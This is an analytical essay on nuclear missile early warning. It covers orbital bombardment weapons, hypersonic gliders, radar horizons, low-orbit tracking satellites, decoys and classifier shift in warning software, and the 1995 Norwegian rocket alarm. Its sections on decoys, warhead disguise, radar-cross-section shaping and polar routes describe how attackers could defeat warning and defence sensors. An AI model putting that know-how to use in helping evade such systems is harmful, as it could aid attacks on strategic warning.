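A warhead sent from China to the central United States over the South Pole would travel roughly 29,000 kilometres and take about an hour, around twice as long as a ballistic missile flying over the Arctic. Infrared satellites would therefore detect the launch about an hour before impact, but proof that the rocket carried a weapon might come only in the last six minutes. Over the Arctic, the same warhead would cover 10,000 kilometres in about 22 minutes, roughly ten minutes faster than a ballistic warhead.

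Other evidence could reveal the disguise. States normally announce their satellites, and radars that track objects in orbit might detect an unannounced one. The disguise would also fail for a large attack, because dozens of rockets rising from missile silos would not look like satellite launches. It works best for one or a few rockets from a site that also launches satellites.

### China's flights in 2021

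On 16 October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had used a fractional orbital bombardment system to release a hypersonic glider, which missed its target by about 40 kilometres. The newspaper later corrected its account, saying there had been two tests, on 27 July and 13 August. China's foreign ministry said the country had carried out a routine test of a reusable space vehicle.

General John Hyten, a former vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the fullest official description. SpaceWar's *US Space Force raises alarm over Chinas orbital hypersonic weapons* quotes him as saying that the weapon went around the world and released a glider, which flew back to China and hit a target there. He was presumably using "hit" loosely, since the glider missed by 40 kilometres.

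Outsiders could confirm little of this. Christy (2021), writing to a mailing list for satellite observers, pointed out that the Soviet tests had left rocket stages and debris in the public catalogue of orbiting objects, while the Chinese test had left none. That would fit a flight that came down before completing an orbit, but it does not show what the vehicle was for. The American account is more credible than the Chinese one because the United States was watching with its own sensors, though it has not published their data. Public information alone gives no firm basis for labelling the flight "spaceplane" or "weapon".

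If Hyten's account is right, the vehicle had no impact point at burnout and could still turn after it left orbit. The defender would learn from the braking burn that an attack was under way, but could narrow the target only to a broad area.

### The radar horizon

Radar has the opposite weakness. It can measure a glider or an orbiting warhead well, but only once the object rises above the horizon. Ignoring hills and the bending of radio waves in air, a radar can see an object at height h from a ground distance of

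d = R·arccos(R/(R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. To turn distance into time, suppose the radar stands beside the target and the weapon flies straight towards it. A ballistic warhead with a range of 10,000 kilometres is then about 1,200 kilometres up, and already past its highest point, when it rises over the horizon. The orbital weapon is at 150 kilometres, the height that FAS gives for a rival Soviet design.

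| Weapon | Height | Ground distance | Speed over the ground | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic warhead | 1,200 km | 3,640 km | 5.4 km/s on average | 11 minutes |
| Orbital weapon | 150 km | 1,370 km | 7.6 km/s | 3 minutes |
| Glider, early in its glide | 50 km | 800 km | 6 km/s | 2 minutes |
| Glider, late in its glide | 37 km | 690 km | 3.5 km/s | Over 3 minutes |

The glider allows more time late in its flight than early on, despite flying lower, because it is much slower. Braking hardly changes the time for the orbital weapon, which would be lower when it appeared but also slower.

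The difference is larger for radars placed far forward, in Alaska or Greenland. A ballistic warhead passes so high that a forward radar can detect it thousands of kilometres away and add many minutes of warning. The same radar can't detect a glider until it comes within several hundred kilometres, and the glider can steer around a radar at a known position. Andrea Yaffe, a Pentagon official, told the US Senate that the gliders on China's DF-17 and DF-27 missiles were designed to evade early-warning radars (Yaffe 2025, *Written Statement of Ms. Andrea Yaffe*). An orbital weapon cannot turn much, but its operator can choose a path over the South Pole to avoid the radars facing north.

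In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider travelling an intercontinental distance arrived somewhat sooner than a ballistic missile on a minimum-energy trajectory, but later than one on a depressed trajectory. This weakens the common claim that gliders are exceptionally fast. The glider reduces radar warning mainly by flying low.

### How many by 2035

In May 2025 DIA (2025) released an unclassified assessment of the missiles that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would have to face. AFCEA's *The DIA Predicts Missile Threats for Next 10 Years* sets out its figures:

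| Weapon | China, 2025 | China, 2035 | Russia, 2025 | Russia, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted hypersonic weapons | 600 | 4,000 | 200–300 | 1,000 |
| Orbital bombardment systems | 0 | 60 | 0 | Fewer than 12 |

The hypersonic row combines gliders with aeroballistic missiles, which manoeuvre but follow a partly ballistic path, so it does not give a separate number of gliders. The agency thought China might already have deployed a conventionally armed glider that could reach Alaska. Yaffe testified that a defender might be unable to tell whether an intercontinental missile with a conventional payload was nuclear.

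The assessment does not explain how the agency made its projections, and it was meant to illustrate the threat a new defence would have to meet, so the projections are better read as planning figures than as forecasts. The orbital row still matters for detection software. If developers take the frequency of each class from present inventories, orbital weapons start with a prior of zero, so developers would have to add the class before any country deployed such a weapon.

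### Satellites in lower orbits

The main American response is a large network of infrared satellites about 1,000 kilometres up, which the Space Force's Space Development Agency is buying in batches called tranches. The older warning satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometres. Since brightness falls with the square of distance, a glider directly below a satellite appears about 1,300 times brighter from the lower orbit. But sunlit cloud in the same pixel brightens by the same factor, so the lower orbit helps distinguish the glider from background clutter only if each pixel covers less ground.

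A satellite in low orbit can watch a given place for only about ten minutes, so many satellites have to track a target in turn, with at least two watching at once for a stereo view. GAO puts the planned network at 300 to 500 or more satellites, including those that relay the data. Each satellite lasts about five years.

Published test results are modest. Albon (2024) reports in *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch* that two of the agency's experimental satellites observed an American hypersonic test flight from Virginia in June 2024. The agency said the satellites had "successfully collected data", which does not mean that software had turned the data into a track in time to warn anyone. Ten tracking satellites were in orbit at the time, and just getting one over a test range at the right moment was difficult.

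GAO reported in January 2026 that the Space Development Agency had not yet shown that its satellite network could produce timely, accurate tracks of hypersonic weapons. The agency did report tracking a short-range ballistic missile through its flight and into its final phase. The eight tracking satellites in the demonstration tranche detected launches only when an operator commanded them in advance to record, for ten minutes at a time, and the raw data then took several days to reach the ground. One contractor launched its satellites without onboard image-processing software, and the first of them received it only after nearly two years in orbit.

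Defense Department officials told GAO that the most uncertain part was picking out targets against heavy clutter. A satellite in low orbit moves quickly over the ground, so clouds and coastlines sweep across its image. Each type of sensor needs its own software to suppress them. The Space Development Agency replied that contractors had demonstrated their algorithms several times on a range of targets. Both statements can be true, because detecting a target is easier when the time to look is known in advance than when the satellite has to search continuously.

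The new sensors also create a distribution shift. A library of plumes recorded from a nearly fixed point 36,000 kilometres away does not show how a missile looks from a fast-moving satellite much closer to it, and different contractors' sensors will produce different data. Developers can use physical models to apply what they know to the new sensors, as they do for unseen viewing angles, but they will have few real gliders to check the results against.

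The schedule has slipped as well. GAO found that the Space Development Agency had overestimated how mature its technology was and had no schedule covering the whole network. GAO made six recommendations, and the Defense Department accepted five fully and one in part. The first operational tranche, which began launching in September 2025, was to include 126 data satellites and 28 for warning and tracking (Albon, 2025, *York delivers 21 satellites for Space Development Agency launch*).

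Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) counted 63 of the data satellites in orbit and described their laser links as still unproven. That October, Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to make another attempt to launch 21 data satellites* (2026) covered the tranche's fourth mission, which was to carry 21 more. The first three missions, at 21 satellites each, account for all 63, so it seems no tracking satellite from this tranche had reached orbit by then.

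The agency nevertheless awarded contracts for 72 tracking satellites in December 2025, and Dinner (2026), in *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*, reported another order the following July. Full capability depends on the third tranche, which is due to start launching in 2029. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2026) argues that Russia has a growing incentive to attack such networks with a nuclear weapon in orbit. A network of hundreds can survive losing a few satellites, but a nuclear explosion in space could disable many at once.

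### Where the warning chain fails

| Step | Glider | Orbital weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared detection of the launch | Works | Works |
| Identifying the rocket | Works for a known rocket, but may suggest a ballistic warhead | Works for a known rocket, but may suggest a satellite |
| Predicting the impact point at burnout | Fails | Fails |
| Infrared tracking after burnout | Probably possible for much of the glide, with a thin margin | Little to see before braking |
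| Radar confirmation | Late, and the glider can avoid forward radars | Late, and only if a radar faces the right way |

The top row has the strongest evidence because both weapons need rockets of a size that infrared satellites have detected for decades. SpaceWar's *Leicester researchers analyse consequences of China space weapon test* (2021) reported that the University of Leicester's space specialists made the same point about orbital weapons after the Chinese test. The Strategist's *Can US missile-defence systems handle China's new missiles?* claimed that combining orbital flight with a glider would let China get around American early-warning systems. That claim is fair for the radars but too strong for the system as a whole.

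Impact prediction is the clearest failure, and better training data cannot fully repair it, because the flight path at burnout does not yet contain information about the target. Software can still map the places a glider could reach, or warn that an object in orbit could come down anywhere along its track. These outputs are less useful to a commander who has to decide whether North America is under attack, but they are safer than a precise but unfounded impact point in the Pacific. No public document shows which of these the operational software produces.

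Late radar confirmation is harder to work around, because the American system relies on dual phenomenology, the confirmation of an attack by two different kinds of sensor. For most of a glider's flight, infrared may be the only evidence. The low-orbit satellites will provide more infrared data, but a second infrared sensor can make the same errors about clouds or heat as the first. Commanders would have to trust infrared alone or wait for a radar report that leaves them two or three minutes.

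This matters less in a large attack, because hundreds of ballistic missiles launched alongside a few gliders would still set off the ordinary warning. The greater danger is a small first strike on command centres or bomber bases, timed to land before the main attack. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, dismissed that possibility, arguing that the Soviet Union would not put enough warheads into orbit to destroy America's 40 bomber bases. American bombers now use far fewer bases, and the Defense Intelligence Agency expects China to have 60 orbital weapons by 2035.

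## Decoys and other penetration aids

A ballistic missile on an ordinary path can still mislead warning software through what it releases after its motor stops, whereas gliders and orbital weapons do so through the paths they take. Penetration aids include decoys, clouds of radar-reflecting wire called chaff, and radio jammers. Engineers developed them to defeat interceptors, so most of the public evidence comes from missile defence. Telling warheads from everything around them is called discrimination. Missile warning depends less on discrimination than missile defence does, because satellites have usually detected the launch before any decoy appears.

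### Why a balloon keeps up with a warhead

Gravity pulls on an object of mass m with a force GMm/r², where M is the Earth's mass, r the distance from its centre and G the gravitational constant. Dividing by m gives the acceleration:

a = GM/r²

In the near-vacuum of midcourse, an object's mass does not affect its path, so a balloon and a warhead released together at the same velocity follow the same path. Small differences in release speed do separate them. A difference of half a metre per second puts two objects roughly half a kilometre apart after 20 minutes.

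Launch debris accompanies a warhead even if the attacker adds no decoys. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010), the public summary of a secret study by scientists who advise the US government, points out that a defence also has to tell warheads from this debris. North Korea has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage. The American Physical Society notes that if North Korea did this to a missile's last stage, some fragments could have radar returns similar to the warhead's.

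The atmosphere eventually separates light objects from heavy ones. Drag slows an object moving at speed v through air of density ρ by

a = ρv²/(2β), where β = m/(C_D·A)

Here A is the frontal area and C_D the drag coefficient, which depends on shape. To take two illustrative values, at a height of 100 kilometres and a speed of 7 kilometres per second, an object with a β of 10 kilograms per square metre slows by about 1.4 metres per second every second, while one with a β of 5,000 slows by about 0.003. But a warhead at that height is less than a minute from the ground, and a heavier decoy falls further before drag distinguishes it from a warhead, so this evidence comes too late for anyone deciding how to respond to the warning.

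### What sensors can compare before re-entry

An infrared sensor measures brightness, which depends on an object's temperature, surface area and emissivity (how readily the surface radiates). In a single band, a small warm object can look the same as a large cool one. The ratio between two bands gives the temperature if the emissivity is the same in both. The brightness then gives the product of area and emissivity. Temperature changes over time also help tell objects apart, because a heavy warhead warms or cools slowly, while an empty shell soon reaches a new temperature when it enters sunlight or the Earth's shadow.

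Radar measures how strongly an object reflects, known as its radar cross-section. If that value rises and falls regularly, the object is probably spinning or wobbling, and the pattern depends on its shape and how its mass is distributed. Shorter wavelengths show more detail. The large early-warning radars use waves about 66 centimetres long, comparable to the size of a warhead, so they reveal little about its shape. X-band radars use waves of about 3 centimetres and show far more.

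The radars that contribute most to warning are therefore among the worst at distinguishing warheads from decoys. The United States has one large floating X-band radar for this task, but it has a narrow field of view and must be positioned in advance. A newer radar in Alaska can observe several missiles at once, but it uses a longer wavelength and provides less detail.

### Imitation and disguise

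An attacker can build decoys that imitate a warhead, or disguise the warhead as a decoy. The second approach, called anti-simulation, is often easier because the attacker can choose an appearance that is simple to copy. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a study by the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT, gives the example of a warhead inside a balloon, released among empty balloons. It also describes signature diversity, in which every object looks slightly different so that the warhead does not stand out.

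Let x be the sensor measurements. Imitation changes p(x|decoy) until it resembles p(x|warhead), while disguise changes p(x|warhead). Diversity spreads both distributions until they overlap. All three can cause concept shift, and a state can prepare this shift in secret by not using its decoys in tests that others observe.

Disguise is especially dangerous when software sorts objects in stages. Sessler and colleagues described bulk filtering, in which a defence quickly rejects objects that look nothing like the expected warhead so that its sensors can focus on the rest. This step may reject a disguised warhead. The false-track filter for SBIRS carries a similar risk if it hides rejected tracks from operators.

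### What changes for warning

Decoys seldom affect whether warning satellites detect a launch, because the satellites sense burning motors and most decoys have none. Wright, who also co-wrote the 2000 study, cites data showing that missiles can release objects within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout. By then a satellite has usually had minutes to observe the plume.

Wright suggests that an attacker might add cheap boosters without warheads to a salvo to exhaust space-based interceptors. Warning software would count the launches correctly but overestimate the number of weapons.

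Ordinary decoys do the most harm to estimates of the number of warheads. Sessler and colleagues considered a hypothetical attack in which ten missiles carried a total of two nuclear warheads and 500 decoys against 250 interceptors. If the defence could not tell the objects apart, it would have less than a 50% chance of intercepting a given warhead and less than a 25% chance of intercepting both. Even then, a warning crew would know that ten missiles were on their way, where they came from and roughly where they were going.

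The crew could also work out the maximum number of warheads without examining any balloons. If intelligence shows that this type of missile carries at most one warhead, ten missiles carry at most ten. But if the software mistakes a missile that can carry ten warheads for one that can carry only one, the error could be larger than any the decoys cause.

Decoys have less effect on estimates of where an attack is aimed. Decoys released with a single warhead follow its path and point to the same target area. But a missile with several warheads may change course between releases, and decoys dropped along the way could suggest targets that the attacker has not chosen. This could matter to a commander trying to judge whether an attack is aimed at missile silos or cities. The Army Science Board (1989) noted the link between decoys and attack assessment when it reviewed the first phase of a planned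 American missile shield. The shield was to choose which warheads to engage, so it needed a reliable assessment of the attack in midcourse.

Other penetration aids mainly interfere with radar. Chaff and jamming can conceal how many objects are present, but a satellite launcher has no reason to use either, so their appearance is itself evidence of a weapon or a weapon test. A warhead with a smaller radar cross-section σ is harder to detect, but a radar's maximum range shrinks only with the fourth root:

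R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Sessler and colleagues estimated that shaping a warhead could cut its return to an X-band radar by a factor of about 10,000, but to an early-warning radar by a factor of only ten or somewhat more. A tenfold cut reduces the radar's detection range by 44%. That could delay radar confirmation, unless the horizon already limits when the radar can detect the warhead.

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would be more disruptive, because it would leave ionised gas that interferes with radar. The American Physical Society cites Defense Department research from 1963 in which much thinner gas caused average tracking errors of 4 kilometres in radars of the early-warning type and made the apparent size of objects vary by a factor of 10,000. The explosion would leave little doubt that an attack had begun, but the radars might be unable to measure the size of the attack.

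### When two classes overlap

Suppose that software uses a single feature, such as infrared brightness, to separate warheads from decoys. Each class scatters normally around its own average with the same standard deviation, and the averages are d standard deviations apart. If the classes are equally common, the best threshold lies halfway between the averages, and the share of correct answers is

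Φ(d/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 2, each average is one standard deviation from the threshold and the software is right about 84% of the time. The attacker can then change the decoys, the warheads or both:

| Attacker's change | Accuracy of the old rule | Best accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Makes the classes identical | 50% | 50% |
| Swaps their appearances | 16% | 84% |

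After a swap, brightness carries as much information as before, but the software's rule for interpreting it is backwards. Retraining on correctly labelled examples would reverse the rule. If the classes are instead identical, every measurement is equally likely to come from either, so Bayes' rule returns the probability the software started with, and more examples would not improve it.

The 50% figure covers two different kinds of error. If the decoys imitate the warheads perfectly, the old rule still recognises 84% of the warheads but also labels 84% of the decoys as warheads, which inflates the estimated size of the attack. If the warheads are made to look like decoys, the rule labels 84% of them as decoys, and the attack looks smaller than it is.

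When decoys and warheads look identical on one feature, a second feature can still separate them. Suppose the software also measures wobble, which separates the classes by one standard deviation and varies independently of brightness. Together the two features give an accuracy of about 87%. If decoys then match the warheads' brightness exactly, the old rule's accuracy falls to about 56%, because it still relies mostly on brightness. Retraining raises it to 69%, the most that wobble alone allows. Retraining therefore helps only to the extent that the measured features still differ between the classes, and it requires labelled examples of the new decoys, which a defender may not get before an attack.

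Estimating the number of warheads is sometimes easier than finding them. Return to the 502 objects, and suppose that the software still flags 84% of warheads and 16% of decoys. It would flag about 81 objects, nearly all of them decoys. But anyone who knows the two rates can work backwards from the number flagged, F, to the number of warheads, W:

W ≈ (F − 0.159 × 502)/0.683

The estimate is about 2 warheads, with a standard error of about 12. The software could not identify either warhead, but it could report that there were probably no more than about 25.

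This correction is fragile. If new decoys look slightly more like warheads and the software flags 25% of them, it flags about 127 objects, and the same formula gives 69 warheads. The shift is too small to ruin the classifier, but it makes an attack with two warheads look sizeable. The ceiling of ten from the launch count would be much more reliable here.

### What flew in the American tests

The United States has flown decoys in missile defence tests for decades, but the interceptors usually had good information about them in advance. In a January 1991 test reviewed by Sessler and colleagues, an experimental interceptor called ERIS hit a mock warhead flanked by two tethered balloons. It did not have to distinguish the warhead from the balloons, because engineers had programmed in the position to aim for. Its sensor recorded the infrared signatures of all three objects for use in the next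 test.

In March 1992 ERIS used those recorded signatures to distinguish a mock warhead from one balloon. The objects looked as they had in the earlier data, and ERIS reportedly identified the mock warhead but missed it by several metres because the balloon was further away from it than expected.

Two later tests come close to the swap in the table. In August 1996 the MSX satellite watched a missile release 26 objects, and the mock warhead was the brightest. In October 1999, in the first intercept test of the planned national system, the mock warhead was the dimmest object. Software that had learned from the 1996 flight to pick the brightest object would have chosen the wrong one in 1999. The flights show that a mock warhead's brightness relative to the objects around it can differ between tests, but they don't show software failing in this way, because the sensors and test objects differed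 and the engineers knew the right rule each time.

The 1999 interceptor detected the balloon before the warhead, classified the balloon as a decoy and hit the warhead. A prototype ground radar that was only observing the test identified the warhead correctly, switched to a decoy and then switched back. In a 1997 flight, a sensor flew past about nine objects without attempting an intercept. Early accounts suggested that it had identified the mock warhead, but Sessler and colleagues cite a newspaper report, based on a former employee's allegations, that it had selected a decoy.

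The American Physical Society reports that interceptors of the system that now defends the United States hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests from 1999 onwards. Any decoys in those tests were much brighter or much dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference to tell them apart. As of 2021, no test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. In every successful test, planners had chosen a time when the sun would light the target against a dark background.

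Testing easy cases first is reasonable engineering, and a failure to hit may have nothing to do with discrimination. The score of 11 out of 20 is therefore a poor measure of how well the software separates warheads from decoys. A better measure for a learned classifier would be its accuracy on a decoy type withheld from its training, which the published test results don't include.

Flight tests alone could hardly cover every type of countermeasure. Sessler and colleagues thought each kind needed its own series of tests, and that at least 100 intercept tests would be reasonable. At the pace of the past 25 years, 100 tests would take about 125 years. Flights that only observe the objects would be cheaper. Developers could also use simulation and ground measurements, but those would depend on correct assumptions about foreign decoys.

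### How hard good decoys are to make

Sessler and colleagues concluded that any country able to field a long-range missile could also field countermeasures that would defeat the planned American defence. The programme's director, Kadish (2000), told Congress in September 2000 that the programme was meant to stop limited attacks with "unsophisticated countermeasures". They disagreed partly about which threat the defence should be judged against.

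According to FAS, JASON, which advises the US government, found in 2010 that an attacker with enough time, money and expertise could in principle field countermeasures that a defence could not handle at a reasonable extra cost. It added that much was still unknown about how practical they were. The Defense Science Board's *Science & Technology Issues of Early Intercept Ballistic Missile Defense Feasibility* (2011), by a panel that advises the Pentagon, called discrimination in space "still not a completely solved problem". Yet the panel assumed perfect discrimination when it estimated how many interceptors the United States would need. It warned that firing at debris or decoys would devastate the stock of interceptors.

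The Missile Defense Agency (2011) replied that combining precise radar data with infrared sensors in several bands was critical to solving the problem, and that it had a programme to introduce these capabilities gradually. It also argued that the threat of an early interception could force an attacker to release decoys sooner, which would give sensors longer to watch them and small errors in their release longer to grow. Both arguments are sound in principle, because the software would have more features to measure or more time to measure them, but neither approach helps if the attacker has matched every feature the sensors can measure.

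*Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from the Washington research centre CSIS, is the most substantial reply from the defenders' side. It shows that states with large budgets struggled to make penetration aids work. The US Navy's first set for the Polaris missile had chaff and jammers for the wrong frequencies, and its decoys were too small for Soviet radars to detect. The designer of the Soviet defence said that radar operators could tell inflatable decoys from the warhead in tests in 1961, but the laboratory that made the decoys later gave a more favourable account of its programme.

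The Polaris decoys failed because their designers were wrong about the sensors they would face, which is a distribution shift on the attacker's side. CSIS argues that an attacker can never be sure of having avoided such a shift, because the defender might observe the attacker's flight tests and then secretly change its discrimination software. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) says that countermeasures can in principle be light, credible and easy to deploy, but CSIS quotes its judgement that an adversary would find it hard to trust them without extensive testing.

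The American Physical Society's 2025 report agrees with the critics. It acknowledges that decoys built to imitate warheads might need flight tests, but argues that ground tests, which outsiders can't watch, might be enough for balloons that enclose warheads. When an earlier version appeared in 2022, the Missile Defense Agency disputed its findings and pointed to recent successful tests and a favourable report from the Pentagon's testers, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The society's report also quotes the testers' conclusion that the system can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. Its case is not fully independent of the 2000 study, because it cites that study on balloon decoys and the physicist Steve Fetter worked on both.

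CSIS argues persuasively that a cautious attacker could not count on decoys to get a warhead past interceptors. But decoys that fool a classifier only some of the time can still affect warning by distorting its estimate of the number of warheads, as in the example of the 502 objects. This can happen even if the attacker did not intend or test it.

### Adding something else to measure

The United States is still looking for sensors that can tell warheads from decoys. On 4 February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for low-cost sensors that could do this and track ballistic and hypersonic missiles from satellites or ground-based interceptors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports that the office wanted prototypes in the laboratory within nine months of a contract and in orbit within one or two years, from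 companies able to build at least 100 a year. The notice mentions radio-frequency sensors, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

The Missile Defense Agency has a separate project, the discriminating space sensor. Albon (2024) reported in *Missile Defense Agency eyes discriminating space sensor launch by 2029* that the agency had finished ground-testing the concept and was ready to build a prototype for orbit. An earlier plan for a network of tracking satellites ended in 2013, partly because the satellites would have been too far from their targets to provide useful data for discrimination.

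A new kind of measurement is the right remedy when decoys match warheads on existing measurements. An attacker who has built decoys to fool radar and infrared sensors may not have prepared them for lidar. But the software would start with no lidar records of foreign warheads or decoys, a problem with any new kind of sensor.

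## Space launches and conventional missile use as changes in the background

Warning software has to learn what both missiles and harmless events look like. The harmless events have changed a lot in ten years, though no state was trying to confuse anyone. Rockets fly to orbit nearly four times as often as in 2015, from new places and on new vehicles. In some recent wars, states have also fired dozens of ballistic missiles a day.

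### More launches, and different ones

*Satellite statistics*, on the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website Jonathan's Space Pages, lists a record 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, up from the 263 the site listed for 2024. Other tallies differ by a few launches a year.

| Year | Orbital attempts | Year | Orbital attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 87 | 2021 | 146 |
| 2016 | 85 | 2022 | 186 |
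| 2017 | 91 | 2023 | 223 |
| 2018 | 114 | 2024 | 263 |
| 2019 | 102 | 2025 | 329 |
| 2020 | 114 | 2026, to 5 December | 286 |

At its current pace 2026 will end with about 308 attempts, the first fall since 2019.

Launch counts differ partly because sources classify some flights differently. AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026) cites a SpaceNews count of 324 launches for 2025, which leaves out five Starship tests that stopped short of orbit by design. McDowell's total is five higher, so he probably included them. These tests cross much of the globe and come down before completing an orbit, as a fractional orbital weapon would.

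Most of the growth in launches comes from a familiar rocket, SpaceX's Falcon 9. Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* lists 329 attempts, of which the United States made 181, including 165 with the Falcon 9. For warning software, this growth is close to a pure prior shift, because launches become more frequent but look much the same as before.

Other changes alter how harmless launches look to a detector. Sixteen new rockets or new versions of old ones first flew in 2026. China recovered an orbital booster for the first time in July, and recovered one from a second type of rocket in August. A booster that lands under power restarts its engines on the way down, so a satellite may record a second plume heading towards the ground. Some small Chinese launchers, such as the Kuaizhou-1A, burn solid fuel and lift off from a truck, much as a mobile missile does.

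Satellite re-entries are increasing too. A network of 10,000 satellites that each last five years will eventually produce five or six re-entries a day. Each satellite glows in the infrared as it crosses the upper atmosphere at well over 7 kilometres per second, so software for detecting hypersonic gliders has to reject more re-entering satellites than it would have ten years ago.

Some kinds of background launch have also become less common. Jonathan's Space Pages lists 1,123 known suborbital launches in 1970, the highest annual total. A library of harmless events from that period would contain many short flights and few of the rockets that dominate today.

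### Missiles fired in war

Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in August 2024 that Russia had fired about 9,600 missiles of all kinds since February 2022. More than a thousand were ballistic missiles, mostly the short-range Iskander-M. Iran fired two salvos in 2024. It then fired about 550 ballistic missiles in the twelve-day war of June 2025, by Israel's count, and more in 2026. These are wartime counts by the side under attack, so they are approximate.

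The change is abrupt, even by an approximate count. Over twelve days in June 2025, Iran fired about 46 ballistic missiles a day, while the world averaged 0.9 orbital launches a day that year. In total, Iran fired about as many missiles as all countries together would test in three years at the 2016 rate.

If developers add every recorded launch to a training set with equal weight, launches of Iranian medium-range missiles will far outnumber the few Russian or Chinese intercontinental tests. A classifier trained to minimise its average error would then be tuned mainly to launches from the most recent war. Developers can prevent this by weighting the classes, but no public document describes whether or how American developers do so.

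### One missile, two possible warheads

On 21 November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. It used the missile again in January 2026. Neither strike used a nuclear warhead. The Pentagon said the Oreshnik was based on the RS-26, which Russia had tested as an intercontinental missile. Software that identifies missiles by their plumes might therefore have classified it as intercontinental, though its path after burnout would soon have ruled out a target in North America.

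The warhead is a harder problem, because the plume looks the same with either payload if the two weigh the same. As with decoys identical to warheads, Bayes' rule then returns the starting probability:

p(nuclear|x) = p(nuclear)

The Iskander-M, which Russia can also arm with either warhead, poses the same problem on a much larger scale.

Past firings are a misleading basis for the prior probability that a missile is nuclear-armed. After n conventional firings and no nuclear ones, a standard estimate of the chance that the next is nuclear is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.1% after 1,000. This estimate assumes that the next firing comes from the same process as the earlier ones. A government's decision to use a nuclear weapon would change that process, and the record of conventional firings would not show the decision. Evidence from outside the missile data, such as movements at warhead storage sites,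 is more useful.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

In the best-known case of an unfamiliar but harmless launch, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, at dawn on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. The fullest account is a Washington Post article by David Hoffman, reprinted in the Congressional Record with *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate (Roberts, 1998).

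Norway had launched 607 research rockets since 1962. This one, a four-stage Black Brant XII with surplus American engines, was bigger than any of them. Its last stage burned out after 93 seconds, and the rocket climbed almost straight up to about 1,450 kilometres. It fell near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch, more than 1,000 kilometres from Russia according to the Jamestown Foundation.

Norway's foreign ministry sent neighbouring countries a letter on 21 December 1994 announcing a launch between 15 January and 10 February, depending on the weather. The letter reached the Russian government but not the radar crews.

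A Russian early-warning radar detected the rocket as it rose above the horizon. American Trident submarines sometimes patrolled the nearby seas. In Frontline's interview *bruce blair*, Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said that the Russian military always took unidentified launches from there seriously. Russian planners also feared that a single missile might explode high above the atmosphere and blind the radars before a larger attack. Hoffman's article gave the possible flight time to the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula as five or six minutes.

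The commander of the radar forces, Anatoly Sokolov, said afterwards that civilian and nuclear missiles look practically the same at the start of their flight. He estimated that the rocket could have travelled up to 3,500 kilometres, which he said was the distance to Moscow. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket that climbs to 1,450 kilometres has enough energy to travel about 3,000, so his range estimate was roughly right. But Moscow is only about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya, so the concern was more reasonable than his figures made it seem.

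Hoffman's source for what happened next was Nikolai Devyanin, chief designer of the Russian nuclear briefcase. Devyanin said the radar operators risked a reprimand for a false alarm but also feared missing a real attack. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A general on duty passed on the alert, which activated the three briefcases held by President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his commanders.

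### How serious the alarm was

Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) compiles Western and Russian accounts of the incident that disagree widely. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. The former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov wrote that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the alert went to the highest level but reportedly never reached the missile launch crews. An officer at the warning station told the newspaper Izvestia that the crew soon saw the rocket heading for Spitsbergen.

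Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, told Russia Matters that he rated the danger three out of ten. He thought the alarm had probably stopped at the command centre of the warning forces, and found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Yeltsin and the warning forces both had a motive to exaggerate. Yeltsin was fighting a humiliating war in Chechnya, and the warning forces were resisting a merger with the missile forces.

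Podvig had earlier been less sceptical. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, a PONARS Eurasia memo for the tenth anniversary, he said the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless. He added that the details had never been officially disclosed, which is still the main obstacle to settling the matter.

Podvig's case that Russia was not close to launching is stronger than his case about the briefcase. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that the Soviet warning system distinguished between a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch. After an alarm, leaders could issue a preliminary command that made a launch order physically possible, but the General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig thinks the basic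 procedure has probably survived, although Russian doctrine since 2020 has mentioned launching on warning. Under this procedure, a lone rocket that fell into the sea could hardly have led to a launch, even if the briefcases were open.

Russian officials drew the same conclusion at the time. Alexander Pikayev, who studied the Russian warning system in 1997, argues in Frontline's *alexander pikayev* that the incident showed the system was efficient, because crews checked the launch and informed the leadership. This fairly describes the chain as a whole, but the first classification was still wrong.

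The 607 earlier launches help explain the error because all of them used smaller rockets. They made it very likely that any rocket from Andøya was harmless, so the prior, p(y), favoured a research rocket, but the measurements, x, resembled a Trident more than they resembled anything previously launched from Norway. In September 2026 a German company launched a satellite rocket from Andøya, the first to reach orbit from Western Europe, so radar crews again have to recognise a kind of rocket new to the site.

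### What a launch notice adds

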